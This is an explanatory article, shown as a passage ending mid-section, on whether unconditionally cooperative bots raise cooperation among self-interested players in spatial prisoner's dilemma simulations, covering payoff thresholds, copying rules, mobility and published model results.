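# Can cooperative bots raise cooperation among self-interested people in spatial games?

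## The prisoner's dilemma on a grid: payoffs, copying and clusters

A cooperative bot is a software player that always cooperates, whatever the other players do. Researchers have added such bots to computer models of self-interested populations to see whether the other players cooperate more. The models come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when players copy whatever has worked for others. In the models discussed here, players stand on a grid and interact only with their neighbours. A modest number of bots sustains cooperation in some models where it would otherwise collapse, but in others with seemingly similar rules, the bots make no difference or do harm.

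The operator of an online platform can decide how a bot behaves and how many copies of it to run, but not how users behave. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing social cohesion with cooperative bots in societies of greedy, mobile individuals*, give this as a reason to study bots. People who cooperate unconditionally would serve the same purpose, but they are too rare to rely on.

### The game

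Nearly all of these models use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector does nothing. Each player gets b − c if both cooperate and zero if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b.

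A player who cares only about this one meeting should defect, because defecting saves the cost c whatever the other player does. It brings b instead of b − c against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −c against a defector. But if both players reason this way, each gets 0 when they could have had b − c by cooperating. The game is also "one-shot", meaning that players keep no record of earlier meetings. Nobody can return a favour, punish a cheat or build a reputation, so the most familiar explanations of why people cooperate don't apply here.

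To compare one model with another it helps to get rid of one of the two numbers. Shi and colleagues divide every payoff by b − c, the net gain from mutual cooperation, and write r for c/(b − c). This r is the temptation, and a higher r makes cooperation harder. The payoffs to the player who is choosing then look like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −r |
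| **Player defects** | 1 + r | 0 |

A defector does better than a cooperator by exactly r, whichever choice the partner makes.

Some papers instead report the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c = 1 + 1/r. At a temptation of r = 0.2, the ratio is 6, so each unit of cost to a cooperator gives its partner 6 units of benefit. The ratio is 4 at r = 1/3 and 3.5 at r = 0.4. These three values will come up repeatedly, and even at the "hard" one, r = 0.4, cooperation produces much more benefit than cost.

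The version with a single cost and a single benefit is a special case. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) defines the prisoner's dilemma by the order of its four payoffs alone: a lone defector does best, then two cooperators, then two defectors, and a lone cooperator does worst. Many games with that order cannot be written with one benefit b and one cost c, so a threshold from one paper cannot always be converted into a value of r.

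In a well-mixed population, there is no grid and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share x of the players cooperate, a cooperator earns x − (1 − x)r per meeting on average and a defector earns x(1 + r). The defector is ahead by r for every x, so if players copy those who earn more, the cooperators disappear. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein point out in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* that a single defector is enough to take over an entire population of cooperators.

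### The grid

On a grid, position rather than chance determines who meets whom. Each site of a square lattice holds one player or is empty. The edges wrap around, so the far-right site in each row is next to the far-left one, and every site has the same number of neighbouring sites. Some models count only the four sites above, below, left and right as neighbours, while others include the diagonals for a total of eight, and this difference matters a good deal.

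Each player plays against all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. It makes the same choice towards all of them, so a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defector cannot defect against the defector alone.

Density is the share of sites that hold a player. Shi and colleagues use a grid of 100 by 100 sites, each with four neighbouring sites, so a density of 0.6 means 6,000 players, who have 2.4 neighbours each on average if placed at random. An empty neighbouring site adds nothing to a player's payoff. Empty sites matter most when players can move into them for a higher payoff, as they can in that model and in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (2009). Other models have no empty sites, and nobody moves. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024), for example, Si, He and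 colleagues fill a grid of about 100,000 sites and give every player eight neighbours.

### Two ways to copy a neighbour

From time to time, a player in these models looks at what its neighbours have earned and may copy the strategy of one of them, rather than working out the best move for itself. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, lists many such rules and notes that no general law of nature dictates any of them, so the modeller has to choose. Most of the work described below uses one of two rules.

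Under the best-earner rule, a player compares its total with those of all its neighbours and copies the strategy of whoever earned most. If the player itself earned most, it keeps its current strategy. Martin Nowak and Robert May used this rule in the 1992 model that started the subject, and Shi and colleagues use it too. The rule involves no chance, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. A player copies the top earner whether that neighbour earned 0.01 more than it did or 3 more.

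The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, is looser. The player picks one neighbour at random, good earner or bad, and copies that neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)]).

The selection strength s determines how closely copying follows differences in payoff. Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, an early source for this rule on a grid, instead uses a noise level K, which equals 1/s.

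If a neighbour earned 0.4 more than the player, the player copies that neighbour 98 times in 100 at s = 10, the value Si and colleagues normally use. This falls to 60 times in 100 at s = 1 and 51 at s = 0.1, which is close to chance. The rule also allows mistakes. The player copies a neighbour who earned 0.4 *less* about 2 times in 100 at s = 10, and 40 times in 100 at s = 1. Because s multiplies the payoffs, its value can be interpreted only relative to their scale, and two papers that both report s = 10 may have different amounts of noise.

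Even when s is very large, the Fermi rule differs from the best-earner rule, because a player using the Fermi rule sees only one randomly chosen neighbour instead of the whole neighbourhood and may miss the best earner.

Nowak and colleagues defend weak selection as realistic for human affairs because a person's success depends on many things, so the payoff from one game should only slightly influence whom others imitate. That seems fair about life in general, but it is less obviously right for a setting in which people can see a score and little else. People may also not imitate better-earning neighbours at all. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) report in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that such imitation did not emerge in experiments.

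Copying can spread only what somebody is already doing, which will matter once bots are added. If the last cooperator in a population switches to defection, cooperation cannot return, because there is nobody left to copy it from.

### Why clusters of cooperators can survive

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners. On a grid, players copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to form clusters, where they mostly meet one another and collect most of the benefits that cooperators provide. The survival of cooperators through this clustering is usually called network reciprocity.

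On a full grid where each player has four neighbours, a cooperator at the border between a patch of cooperators and a patch of defectors earns 3 − r if three of its neighbours cooperate and one defects. A defector at the border who touches two cooperators earns 2(1 + r). The cooperator earns more only if 3 − r > 2 + 2r, so r must be below 1/3. At r = 0.2 the cooperator earns 2.8 and the defector 2.4, while at r = 0.4 the cooperator earns 2.6 and the defector 2.8. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not prove what a whole population will do.

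The same limit applies whenever the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, not just when they have three and two.

| Cooperating neighbours: cooperator / defector | r = 0.2 | r = 1/3 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 1.6 against 1.2 | 1.33 against 1.33 | 1.2 against 1.4 |
| 3 / 2 | 2.8 against 2.4 | 2.67 against 2.67 | 2.6 against 2.8 |
| 4 / 3 | 4 against 3.6 | 4 against 4 | 4 against 4.2 |

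When a cooperator and a defector have the same number of cooperating neighbours, the defector earns r more in each of its four meetings, or 4r in total. One extra cooperating neighbour adds 1 + r to the cooperator's payoff. This outweighs the defector's advantage when 1 + r > 4r, which again gives r < 1/3.

Schweitzer and colleagues work through these border comparisons for the best-earner rule and show that a cooperator on the border can earn less than the defector beside it and still not switch. At r = 0.2, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.6, more than any of those neighbours. But a cooperator on the border often has another cooperator behind it, inside the cluster, who earns 4. It copies that neighbour and so keeps cooperating. At r = 0.4, the defector earns 4.2 while the interior cooperator still earns 4, so the cooperator on the border copies the defector instead.

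As an example, a square block of nine cooperators starts in a grid full of defectors, and everyone updates at the same time by the best-earner rule. Twelve defectors each touch one cooperator in the block and earn 1 + r. The cooperators in the middle of each side earn 3 − r, and those at the corners earn 2 − 2r. At r = 0.2, the defectors earn 1.2, the mid-side cooperators 2.8 and the corner cooperators 1.6, so all twelve defectors become cooperators. The block has 21 members after one round and 33 after two, and it keeps growing. At r = 0.4, the defectors earn 1.4, the mid-side cooperators 2.6 and the corner cooperators 1.2, so only the four defectors opposite the middle of a side become cooperators. The cluster stops growing at 13 because the defectors in its notches each touch two cooperators and earn 2.8, more than either of those cooperators.

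Schweitzer and colleagues saw this growth from 9 to 13 in their simulations, for payoffs that put cooperators in a similar position. So on a full grid, cooperation can survive above 1/3 in small clusters that no longer spread. But in the model of Shi and colleagues, where players update one at a time, can move, and share the grid with empty sites, cooperation does not survive above 1/3 without bots.

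With eight neighbours, a cooperator's handicap is 8r instead of 4r, but one extra cooperating neighbour is still worth only 1 + r, so the limit falls to r = 1/7, or about 0.14. Si and colleagues find in their simulations that clusters alone sustain cooperation up to a temptation of about 0.13. The two numbers may be close partly by luck, since their players follow the Fermi rule and the calculation considers only which player is ahead. Still, having more neighbours clearly lowers the limit. At r = 0.2, cooperators can survive without bots on the four-neighbour grid if the density is moderate, but not on the eight-neighbour grid. The bots in the two papers therefore start from very different conditions, even though the game is the same.

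In terms of b and c, if each player has k neighbours, a cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than a defector earns more than the defector when b/c is larger than k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derive the same condition differently in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. They assume weak selection and ask when the strategy of a single cooperator, placed at random among N players, has a better than 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to everyone, which is the chance for a strategy with neither advantage nor disadvantage. In their calculation, too, a cooperator competing with a defector has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has.

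Their result also depends on the copying rule. The condition b/c > k holds when a player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, with higher earners more likely to be copied. If the player may also keep its old strategy, the condition tightens to b/c > k + 2, which lowers the limit on a four-neighbour grid from r = 1/3 to r = 0.2. If a successful player is instead chosen first and then imposes its strategy on a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. Under that rule, the high earnings of cooperators inside a cluster have no effect, because only the earnings of players on the border count, and defectors earn more there.

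Noise also affects whether cooperators survive. In Szabó and Tőke's model, a player's payoffs include a game against itself, which helps cooperators, and a cooperator gets nothing when it meets a defector. Their numbers therefore do not convert to r, but results at different noise levels can be compared within the model. With mutual cooperation worth 1, cooperators on a four-neighbour grid survive until a defector's payoff against a cooperator reaches about 1.85 when the noise level K is 0.1, but they are gone by 1.66 when K is 0.5. Near the limit they survive only as scattered colonies, which drift, merge, split and sometimes vanish.

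Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared games on grids with the same games in well-mixed populations. He found that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, an effect known as network reciprocity, but only for a "small but important parameter range". Bots would be most useful outside that range.

### Ordinary players, bots and zealots

Papers in this field often call the self-interested players "humans" or "normal individuals". Si and colleagues refer to "human cooperation" in their summary, although their study had no human participants. They simulated what they call an ordinary player, which is a few lines of code that add up payoffs and apply a copying rule. This code stands for a human, but the simulation can't show how well it does so.

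The cooperative bot never copies other players and cooperates in every meeting, whether its neighbour cooperates or defects. In the model of Shi and colleagues, ordinary players cannot tell which of their neighbours are bots, so they are as likely to copy a bot as an ordinary player who earns equally well. Both papers test bot shares, meaning bots as a fraction of all players, of up to one half. Both measure success by the fraction of *ordinary* players who cooperate. If bots were counted too, a bot share of one half would mean that half of all players cooperated even if every ordinary player defected.

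Earlier work called players of this kind zealots, a term for any human or machine that keeps to one strategy whatever it earns them. A cooperative zealot and a cooperative bot that both stay in one place are mathematically the same, so results about one apply to the other. For Shi and colleagues, bots differ in that a designer can set their number and program them to do more than cooperate, for example to wander around the grid.

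A player that always cooperates keeps cooperation from dying out, since there is always at least one cooperator left to copy. In each round, a cooperating neighbour gets 1 from playing against it, and a defecting neighbour gets 1 + r. Unlike an ordinary cooperator, it never switches to defection, so a neighbour that keeps defecting gets 1 + r from it indefinitely.

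## Simulations in which players can move: what the bots change and how

When a grid has empty sites, a player can leave a bad neighbourhood instead of changing its strategy. This may help or hurt cooperators. They can get away from defectors who exploit them, but defectors can also look for new cooperators, and clusters fall apart if their members leave. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) notes that moving players also meet more of the population, which makes the grid more like a well-mixed population, where defectors win.

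### Players who move at random

In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (2007), Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon let players move at random on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, each with four neighbours. In each round, every player picks a neighbouring site at random and, if it is empty, steps there with probability m. All players update at the same time by the best-earner rule. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector earns 1.4 from a cooperator. The exploited cooperator earns nothing but also loses nothing, so the 1.4 does not convert to a value of r.

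The result depends on whether players copy before or after they move. If they copy first, more cooperators survive with m = 0.1 than without movement over a broad range of densities, and they do best at a density of about 0.75. With m = 1, fewer survive than without movement at every density. At a density of 0.7, cooperators die out once m is above roughly 0.33. In a sparse population, they die out if players move at all, because small isolated clusters of cooperators are safe only until a moving defector reaches them.

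If players move first and copy afterwards, cooperators do much better, and at intermediate densities they take over completely. At a density of 0.24, raising m turns a population of defectors into a population of cooperators. In one example, two cooperators placed among defectors eventually replaced all of them. Vainstein and colleagues explain that a cooperator always benefits from moving away from its last partner before players compare scores. It gets away from a defector before it can copy that defector's strategy, and after meeting another cooperator it takes a good score to a new place, where others may copy it.

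*Spatial social dilemmas* (2015), a later study with the same copying rule, also found that random movement can greatly increase cooperation, as long as players do not move too often and the density is not too low. This is partly because a defector who moves next to a cluster of cooperators often copies them.

Density affects cooperation even when nobody moves. *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (2022) uses a public goods game, in which players decide whether to pay into a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. Without movement, cooperation peaks near the percolation threshold, the density at which occupied sites first join into one cluster that spans the grid. On a four-neighbour grid, the threshold is about 0.59. Cooperators in a much sparser population may do well locally, but nobody further away can copy them, while defectors in a much denser one always have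 someone within reach to exploit. Adding mobile players raised cooperation in sparse populations, but near the best density it could reduce cooperation if the pot grew too little. Shi and colleagues ran most of their detailed tests of bots at a density of 0.6, almost exactly at this threshold.

### Players who move to earn more

Dirk Helbing and Wenjian Yu, in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, simulate success-driven migration, in which players move to earn more. Before copying anyone, a player works out what it would earn from playing the neighbors it would have at each empty site within reach. It moves to the best of these sites if it would earn more there than by staying put. In the main simulations, a player can reach any empty site up to five steps away in each direction, including diagonally, so it chooses among as many as 120 sites.

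Cooperators and defectors follow the same rule, but cooperators attract one another and defectors have to chase cooperators. When two cooperators become neighbours, each gains 1, so both have a reason to stay. When a defector settles next to a cooperator, the defector gains 1 + r and the cooperator loses r, so the cooperator has a reason to leave.

Helbing and Yu tested this by putting a single defector in the middle of a round cluster of 481 players where everyone else cooperated. From time to time, they also gave players a new strategy at random, usually defection. When players could only copy, defection spread through the whole cluster. When they could also move, the cooperators near the edge fled the advancing defectors, and the cluster split into several smaller ones. The defectors ended up on the outside of these, where most copied more successful cooperators.

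*Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents* (Yu and Helbing, 2009), a companion study, shows that there is also a limit to how well a defector can do inside a cluster. With the payoffs used here and r = 0.2, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4.8, which is more than any cooperator can earn, so one of those neighbours is likely to copy it. The defector then earns only 3.6, less than the 4 earned by a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours.

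In another simulation, cooperation emerged even though everyone defected at the beginning. In each round, about 5 per cent of players moved to a random site and received a new strategy, which was defection 95 times in 100. Defection prevailed for almost 20,000 rounds. Then a few cooperators happened to appear next to one another, and cooperation quickly spread to a large majority.

All of this depends on some randomness, or "noise". Without it, clusters of cooperators grow for a while and then everything stops. Yu and Helbing explain that this happens because players move only when they gain by it. The population soon reaches an arrangement that no single move can improve, even if everyone would earn more in a completely different one. A small disturbance can move the population out of this arrangement. When they disturbed 2 per cent of players per round, by shifting them to a neighbouring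 site or by replacing them with new players elsewhere, more players cooperated than with no disturbance. They did not find this benefit when the disturbance only flipped players' strategies.

Roca and Helbing also simulated mobile players, in *Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals* (2011), but made very different assumptions about how players decide. Players know nothing about anyone else's behaviour. They keep doing what has satisfied them, and change their strategy or location when they are dissatisfied. They play a public goods game in which, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Freeloaders will contribute eventually*, each player has up to eight neighbours and can contribute one unit to the pot. Greedier players need a higher payoff to be satisfied. Moderately greedy players came to cooperate and gather in groups, while too much greed destroyed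 cooperation.

Roca told Dambrot (2011, *Cooperation vs. Competition*) that cooperation is hard to explain if people are strong optimisers or imitators, but much easier if they only want to be reasonably satisfied. The ordinary players in Shi and colleagues' model both optimise and imitate. They move to the best site they can reach and copy the best earner they can see, so that model is a hard case for bots.

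### How movement comes to a stop

Shi and colleagues use success-driven migration in which a player can move only to one of the four adjacent sites. On its turn, a player plays against its neighbours, applies the best-earner rule, and then moves if an adjacent empty site would give it a higher payoff than its current one. Each simulation ran for a million time steps, and the published results average the last 5,000 steps of 50 runs.

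Without bots, the limit of r = 1/3 holds in this model at every density. Below that limit, cooperation survives at moderate densities but declines at densities below about 0.4.

In a simulation without bots, at a density of 0.5 and r = 0.2, the players start out scattered at random, so most cooperators have few cooperating neighbours, and many switch to defection. The remaining cooperators move towards one another and form clusters, leaving gaps between themselves and the defectors. Eventually no player can find a better site and movement stops, which is the frozen state. The gaps protect the clusters from defectors but also keep the clusters from growing.

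A gap can trap players. What a player would earn on an adjacent site depends only on who is next to that site, so players more than two steps away do not affect its decision. If all 12 sites within two steps are empty, the player earns zero whether it moves or stays. Two clusters three steps apart may therefore never merge, though their members would gain from it. A defector isolated in the gap does not move either, and it keeps defecting because it has no neighbours to copy.

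In a sparse population, many players start out isolated. If players are placed at random, about 28 per cent have nobody within two steps at a density of 0.1, and about 78 per cent at a density of 0.02. At a density of 0.5, almost no players start out isolated, but gaps open up as they gather into groups.

Freezing is more of a problem with this short reach than it would be if players could look further. Helbing and Yu found that cooperators win a majority under a wider range of payoffs when players can move up to five steps than when they can move only one. But their noiseless simulations eventually froze even with the longer reach.

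### What Shi and colleagues found when they added bots

The bots in this model can move too. On each turn, a bot moves at random with probability p. Otherwise it follows the same success-driven rule as ordinary players and moves only when it can earn more. A bot with p = 1 always moves at random, one with p = 0.01 moves like an ordinary cooperator on about 99 turns out of 100, and one with p = 0 always follows the rule. Shi and colleagues also tested static bots, which never move. Ordinary players can copy bots of every type.

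The main result is a map of cooperation at different densities and temptations, with and without bots. With bots, cooperation becomes high across almost the whole region below r = 1/3, including in sparse and dense populations where it did poorly without them. Some cooperation also survives above r = 1/3, where there was none before.

This map is for p = 0.01 and a bot share of 0.5, so half of all players are bots. At a density of 0.6, that means 3,000 bots and 3,000 ordinary players, and someone with two neighbours will on average have one bot neighbour. Knowing that bots can have this effect at all is useful, but few people would call adding this many a modest intervention.

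Much smaller shares of bots can be enough at a density of 0.6. The table shows the numbers Shi and colleagues report and what they amount to on a grid with 6,000 players.

| Temptation | How the bots move | Bot share | Number of bots | Ordinary players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always at random | About 0.02 | 120 | Cooperation is high |
| 0.2 | Always at random | 0.07 | 420 | All cooperate |
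| 0.2 | At random on 1 turn in 100 | About 0.11 | 660 | Cooperation is high |
| 0.2 | At random on 1 turn in 100 | 0.16 | 960 | All cooperate |
| 0.4 | At random on 1 turn in 100 | About 0.2 | 1,200 | Cooperation survives, but so does defection |
| 0.4 | Always at random | 0.5 | 3,000 | The bots do not help |

The first four rows and the last two show different effects. At r = 0.2 and a density of 0.6, some cooperation survives without bots, and a bot share of 0.02 raises it to a high level. At r = 0.4, cooperation would disappear without bots, and 2 per cent is not enough to prevent this. It takes ten times as many bots just to keep cooperation from disappearing.

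The 2 per cent figure also can't be assumed to hold in sparse populations, where cooperation fails without bots for a different reason. Shi and colleagues found that more bots helped at every density they tested, but the small shares in the table are for a density at which clusters form easily.

The numbers all come from one group's simulations. The group has published its code, so anyone can rerun them or try other settings.

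### How a wandering bot changes things

A bot can affect an ordinary player both by serving as a model to copy and by making a nearby site more attractive. Static bots serve as models as well as any other bots do, which raises the question of how much is added by making sites more attractive.

Shi and colleagues compared the four types of bot at a density of 0.6 and r = 0.2, with bots making up half of the players. With static bots, the population froze and many defectors survived. The same happened with p = 0, because these bots, like ordinary cooperators, stop moving once they can't do any better. Many defectors survived even though half of the players were unconditional cooperators and the temptation was low. With p = 0.01, ordinary players kept moving and cooperation was high. With p = 1, they moved even more, and the cooperators gathered into one exceptionally large cluster.

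So most of the difference came from each bot taking a random step on one turn in 100. With 3,000 bots, that is about 30 random steps across the whole grid in each time step of the simulation.

Shi and colleagues measured how tightly the ordinary cooperators cluster and how well the ordinary defectors are separated from them. The separation measure is positive when defectors stand apart from cooperators and negative when the two are mixed. With static bots or p = 0, the separation measure stayed at around 0.45. With p = 0.01 at a density of 0.5, both measures kept rising until the defectors were gone, and the clusters continued to grow more compact after that. Few ordinary players moved at any one time, but the number did not drop to zero.

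Under the model's rules, a few random steps by a bot could lead to this. If a stranded player has nobody within two steps and a bot wanders to a site two steps away, the player can now step next to the bot and earn 1 as a cooperator or 1.2 as a defector (at r = 0.2), so the player moves. If the bot then wanders on, the player may follow it, and they may eventually come within reach of a cluster. Bots can therefore connect groups that would otherwise never find one another.

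Now take a defector with one cooperating neighbour, again at r = 0.2. It earns 1.2. Two bots happen to end up next to an empty site beside it, so this site offers 2.4, and the defector moves there. Its old neighbour no longer loses 0.2 per round. What follows depends on who acts next:

- If the defector acts next and one of the bots has three other cooperating neighbours, that bot earns 2.8. The defector sees that this is more than its own 2.4 and becomes a cooperator.
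- If each bot has only two other cooperating neighbours, both earn 1.8, and the defector goes on defecting.
- If one of these bots wanders off before the defector's turn, the defector is down to 1.2. The other bot still earns 1.8, so the defector copies it after all.

In each of these cases, the bots simply moved a defector from one situation to another, and in some of the new situations cooperation looked like the better choice. A move can also reduce cooperation, because the defector may land beside an ordinary cooperator who then copies its defection.

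A bot can also help by leaving. Suppose a defector sits in a notch in the edge of a large cluster, with cooperators on three sides. At r = 0.2 the defector earns 3.6, while the neighbour further inside the cluster earns 2.8 because one of its four neighbours is the defector. The defector has no reason to copy anyone, and it can't earn more than 3.6 by moving, because the site it left would be empty and it would have at most three neighbours. If nobody else has a reason to move either, the defector will stay there permanently.

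But suppose one of the defector's neighbours at the edge is a bot, and the bot takes a random step away from the cluster. The defector now earns 2.4. If its turn comes next, it compares this with its inner neighbour's 2.8 and switches to cooperation. An ordinary cooperator in the bot's place might have had no reason to move.

In the same sequence at r = 0.4, however, the defector keeps defecting after the bot leaves, because it earns 2.8 and its inner neighbour earns 2.6. The limit is again r = 1/3, because bots can change who is next to whom but not the payoffs.

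These are single arrangements, chosen because the sums are easy, and a simulation contains thousands of others, but they agree with what Shi and colleagues observed. At r = 0.2, the bots separate defectors from cooperators and the defectors die out. At r = 0.4, the bots still separate them, but defectors survive because they earn more.

### Too much wandering

At r = 0.2, bots that always move at random do best. At r = 0.4, they don't raise cooperation, and neither do other bots that move at random with a probability p above about 0.7. Bots that rarely move at random still help.

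Shi and colleagues attribute this to wandering bots damaging compact clusters. When a bot at the edge of a cluster moves away, it leaves a gap, and a defector who moves in from outside gets three cooperating neighbours. When the temptation to defect is low (r = 0.2), those neighbours keep cooperating because someone deeper in the cluster still earns more than the defector. When it is high (r = 0.4), nobody deeper in the cluster earns more, so the neighbours begin to copy the defector.

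Randomness may matter less under high temptation for another reason. In additional simulations with r between 1/3 and 1/2, bots with p = 0 also did well, which seems inconsistent with the idea that bots help only by taking random steps. The population may be less likely to freeze in this range. Defectors keep approaching cooperators, and any bot that loses by this will move away if it can, so players may keep one another moving without random steps. Shi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

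Cooperation can also survive high temptation without bots. In *Optimization of mobile individuals promotes cooperation in social dilemmas*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) mixed players who copy the best earner nearby with players who instead move away in search of a better neighbourhood. Clusters became larger and more compact than with copiers alone, and cooperation held up under high temptation even though no player had to cooperate unconditionally. The failure above r = 1/3 in the model of Shi and colleagues may therefore be partly due to all of its ordinary players both copying and moving.

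### Very sparse and very dense populations

Even with bots, clusters of cooperators do not form below a density of 0.02 (200 players on 10,000 sites). A bot may draw a lone player along with it, but it will seldom bring that player to anyone else.

Above this level, bots help sparse populations gather. Shi and colleagues measure gathering by the fraction of a player's four neighbouring sites that are occupied, averaged over the ordinary players. This fraction would equal the density if players were placed at random, but with bots it is high even at densities below 0.4. It counts neighbouring defectors as well as cooperators, so cooperation has to be measured separately, by the fraction of cooperators.

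At the other extreme, a density of 0.97 leaves just 300 empty sites. If these are scattered at random, only about 11 per cent of players have one next to them and can move. With so few players able to move, the bots cannot separate defectors from cooperators, so the separation measure is negative and defection survives even at r = 0.2.

### Bots that defect

It matters whether the bots cooperate, because keeping players moving is not enough to raise cooperation. Shi and colleagues tested bots that always defect. These bots kept ordinary players moving, and the population did not freeze, but ordinary defectors stayed mixed in with cooperators, clusters failed to grow, and cooperation did not increase.

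Defecting bots also made cooperative bots less effective. When both kinds were present, cooperation rose only if the cooperative bots made up a large enough share of the total. This could matter on a real platform, where different operators may run cooperative and hostile bots.

Together with the static-bot results, these simulations show that at r = 0.2 neither cooperating nor moving is enough alone to raise cooperation. Static bots cooperate but leave the population immobile, while the movement that defecting bots sustain does not help cooperation.

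### What the players know, and how often they make mistakes

Success-driven migration requires players to know what they would earn on a site where they have never been. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) considered this a rather strong requirement. Their paper, *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studies players who decide whether to move based only on their last encounters.

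Shi and colleagues gave players full information only some of the time. Without it, a player moves at random and, instead of copying a neighbour, compares its earnings with what the other strategy would have earned against the same neighbours. It usually switches if the other strategy would have earned more. Bots still increased cooperation but no longer caused players to gather.

The benefit must come from the times when players do have full information. Without it, a cooperator with two neighbours at r = 0.2 would always gain 0.4 by defecting, whoever those neighbours are. At the sensitivity that Shi and colleagues chose, it switches to defection 98% of the time. A bot can't influence such a player by example, because the player doesn't see how others are doing. The result therefore applies to populations in which people sometimes have this information, and shouldn't be extended to people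 who never do.

A more serious concern is that noise may make the effect smaller. Ordinary players in the basic model never make mistakes and never move without a reason, which is why the population can freeze. Real people move house, change jobs and leave online groups for reasons unrelated to how cooperative their neighbours are. If these moves already keep a population from freezing, bots have less room to raise cooperation.

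In further simulations, Shi and colleagues gave ordinary players a small probability of picking a strategy at random or moving at random. Without bots, a moderate amount of this noise kept the population from freezing, as Helbing and Yu had found. Cooperation was still higher with bots. They stabilised the clusters, which slowed the decline in cooperation.

In the detailed example, which has 5,000 players and a noise probability of 1 in 10,000, the bots add far more random movement than the noise does. Without bots, noise causes about one random move every two time steps. When half of the players are replaced by bots that take a random step on 1 turn in 100, the bots alone make about 25 random moves per time step. A bot's random step also leaves its strategy unchanged, whereas noise can turn a cooperator into a defector. Comparing the bots with ordinary players who move at random equally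 often and never change strategy by mistake would help separate the effect of the bots' cooperation from that of the extra movement.

### The order of steps and the number of neighbours

Vainstein and colleagues got very different results depending on whether players moved before or after they copied. The bots' effect depends less on this order. When Shi and colleagues had players move first, cooperative bots still increased cooperation, but under high temptation, bots that took no random steps now did better than those that did.

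The defector in the notch illustrates why the order of copying and moving could matter. When the bot beside it leaves, the defector's income drops to 2.4 at r = 0.2. If it copies before moving, it becomes a cooperator, but if it moves first, it can step into the site the bot has just left. That site may again have three cooperating neighbours, including the bot, which would bring the defector's income back to 3.6 before it compares itself with anyone.

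Shi and colleagues also limited ordinary players to one action per turn, either moving or copying. A minority of bots still increased cooperation at r = 0.2, and changing the size of the grid made little difference.

The number of neighbours mattered more. With eight or twelve neighbours instead of four, and players able to move to any of these sites, bots still raised cooperation a great deal in sparse populations but reduced it in dense ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that the grid separates players less effectively when they can interact and move over longer distances, so the bots are less able to keep defectors apart from cooperators. At r = 0.2 the clusters also start out weaker, because the limit for eight neighbours is r = 1/7. The harm appears as the grid fills up and players lose the room to move. In some models, cooperative bots also reduce cooperation on a completely full grid,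 where nobody can move.

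## Simulations with fixed positions: when cooperative bots reduce cooperation

On a full grid where nobody can move, a bot has the same neighbours for the whole simulation. It can't draw an isolated player towards a cluster or move away from a defector. It still adds to its neighbours' payoffs and gives them an example to copy, but in several models the net effect is less cooperation.

Early work on well-mixed populations did not show this effect. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012), Naoki Masuda showed that zealous cooperators can bring an entire population to cooperate unless selection is very strong, because players often copy cooperators even though defectors earn more.

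In grid simulations published in 2016, by contrast, zealous cooperators destroyed cooperation. Sharma, Guo and colleagues explain this in *Small Bots, Big Impact* (2023) by how clusters of cooperators normally form and grow. Starting from a random arrangement, cooperators first have to survive long enough to form clusters, and most isolated ones do not. The surviving clusters then expand. Zealots make it harder for clusters to form and slow the growth of those that do.

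### Bots on a full grid with eight neighbours

Si and colleagues placed bots at random on a full grid, and the ordinary players copied others by the Fermi rule with a selection strength of s = 10. Each ordinary player updated about 10,000 times per run. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

Their default bots have a "cooperation level" of 0.9, so not all of them are strictly cooperative. The meaning of this level depends on the version of the model. In the simplest version, which uses discrete strategies, every player is either a cooperator or a defector. In that version, 90 per cent of the bots always cooperate and the other 10 per cent always defect. When half of all players are bots, 45 per cent of the population are permanent cooperators and 5 per cent are permanent defectors.

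When the temptation was below about 0.13, clusters of cooperators would have sustained cooperation without bots, and adding these bots reduced cooperation among the ordinary players. Above 0.13, where such clusters fail, the bots raised ordinary players' cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10 per cent even when half of the players were bots.

The permanent defectors may have caused some of this damage, but cooperative bots can reduce cooperation without them. In *Simple bots breed social punishment in humans* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022), bots that always cooperate also reduced cooperation under the Fermi rule, on a full grid where each player had four neighbours. The game was slightly different because players could give up some of their payoff to punish one another.

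### Why the bots do harm

Suppose half of the players are bots, all of which cooperate. A player then has four bots among its eight neighbours on average. If the other four neighbours defect and r = 0.1, a defector in this position earns 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, while a cooperator, whether a bot or an ordinary player, earns 4 − 4 × 0.1 = 3.6.

At s = 10, this difference of 0.8 means that an ordinary cooperator who compares itself with the defector copies the defector 9,997 times in 10,000. A defector who compares itself with the bot copies the bot only 3 times in 10,000, because the bot earns too little.

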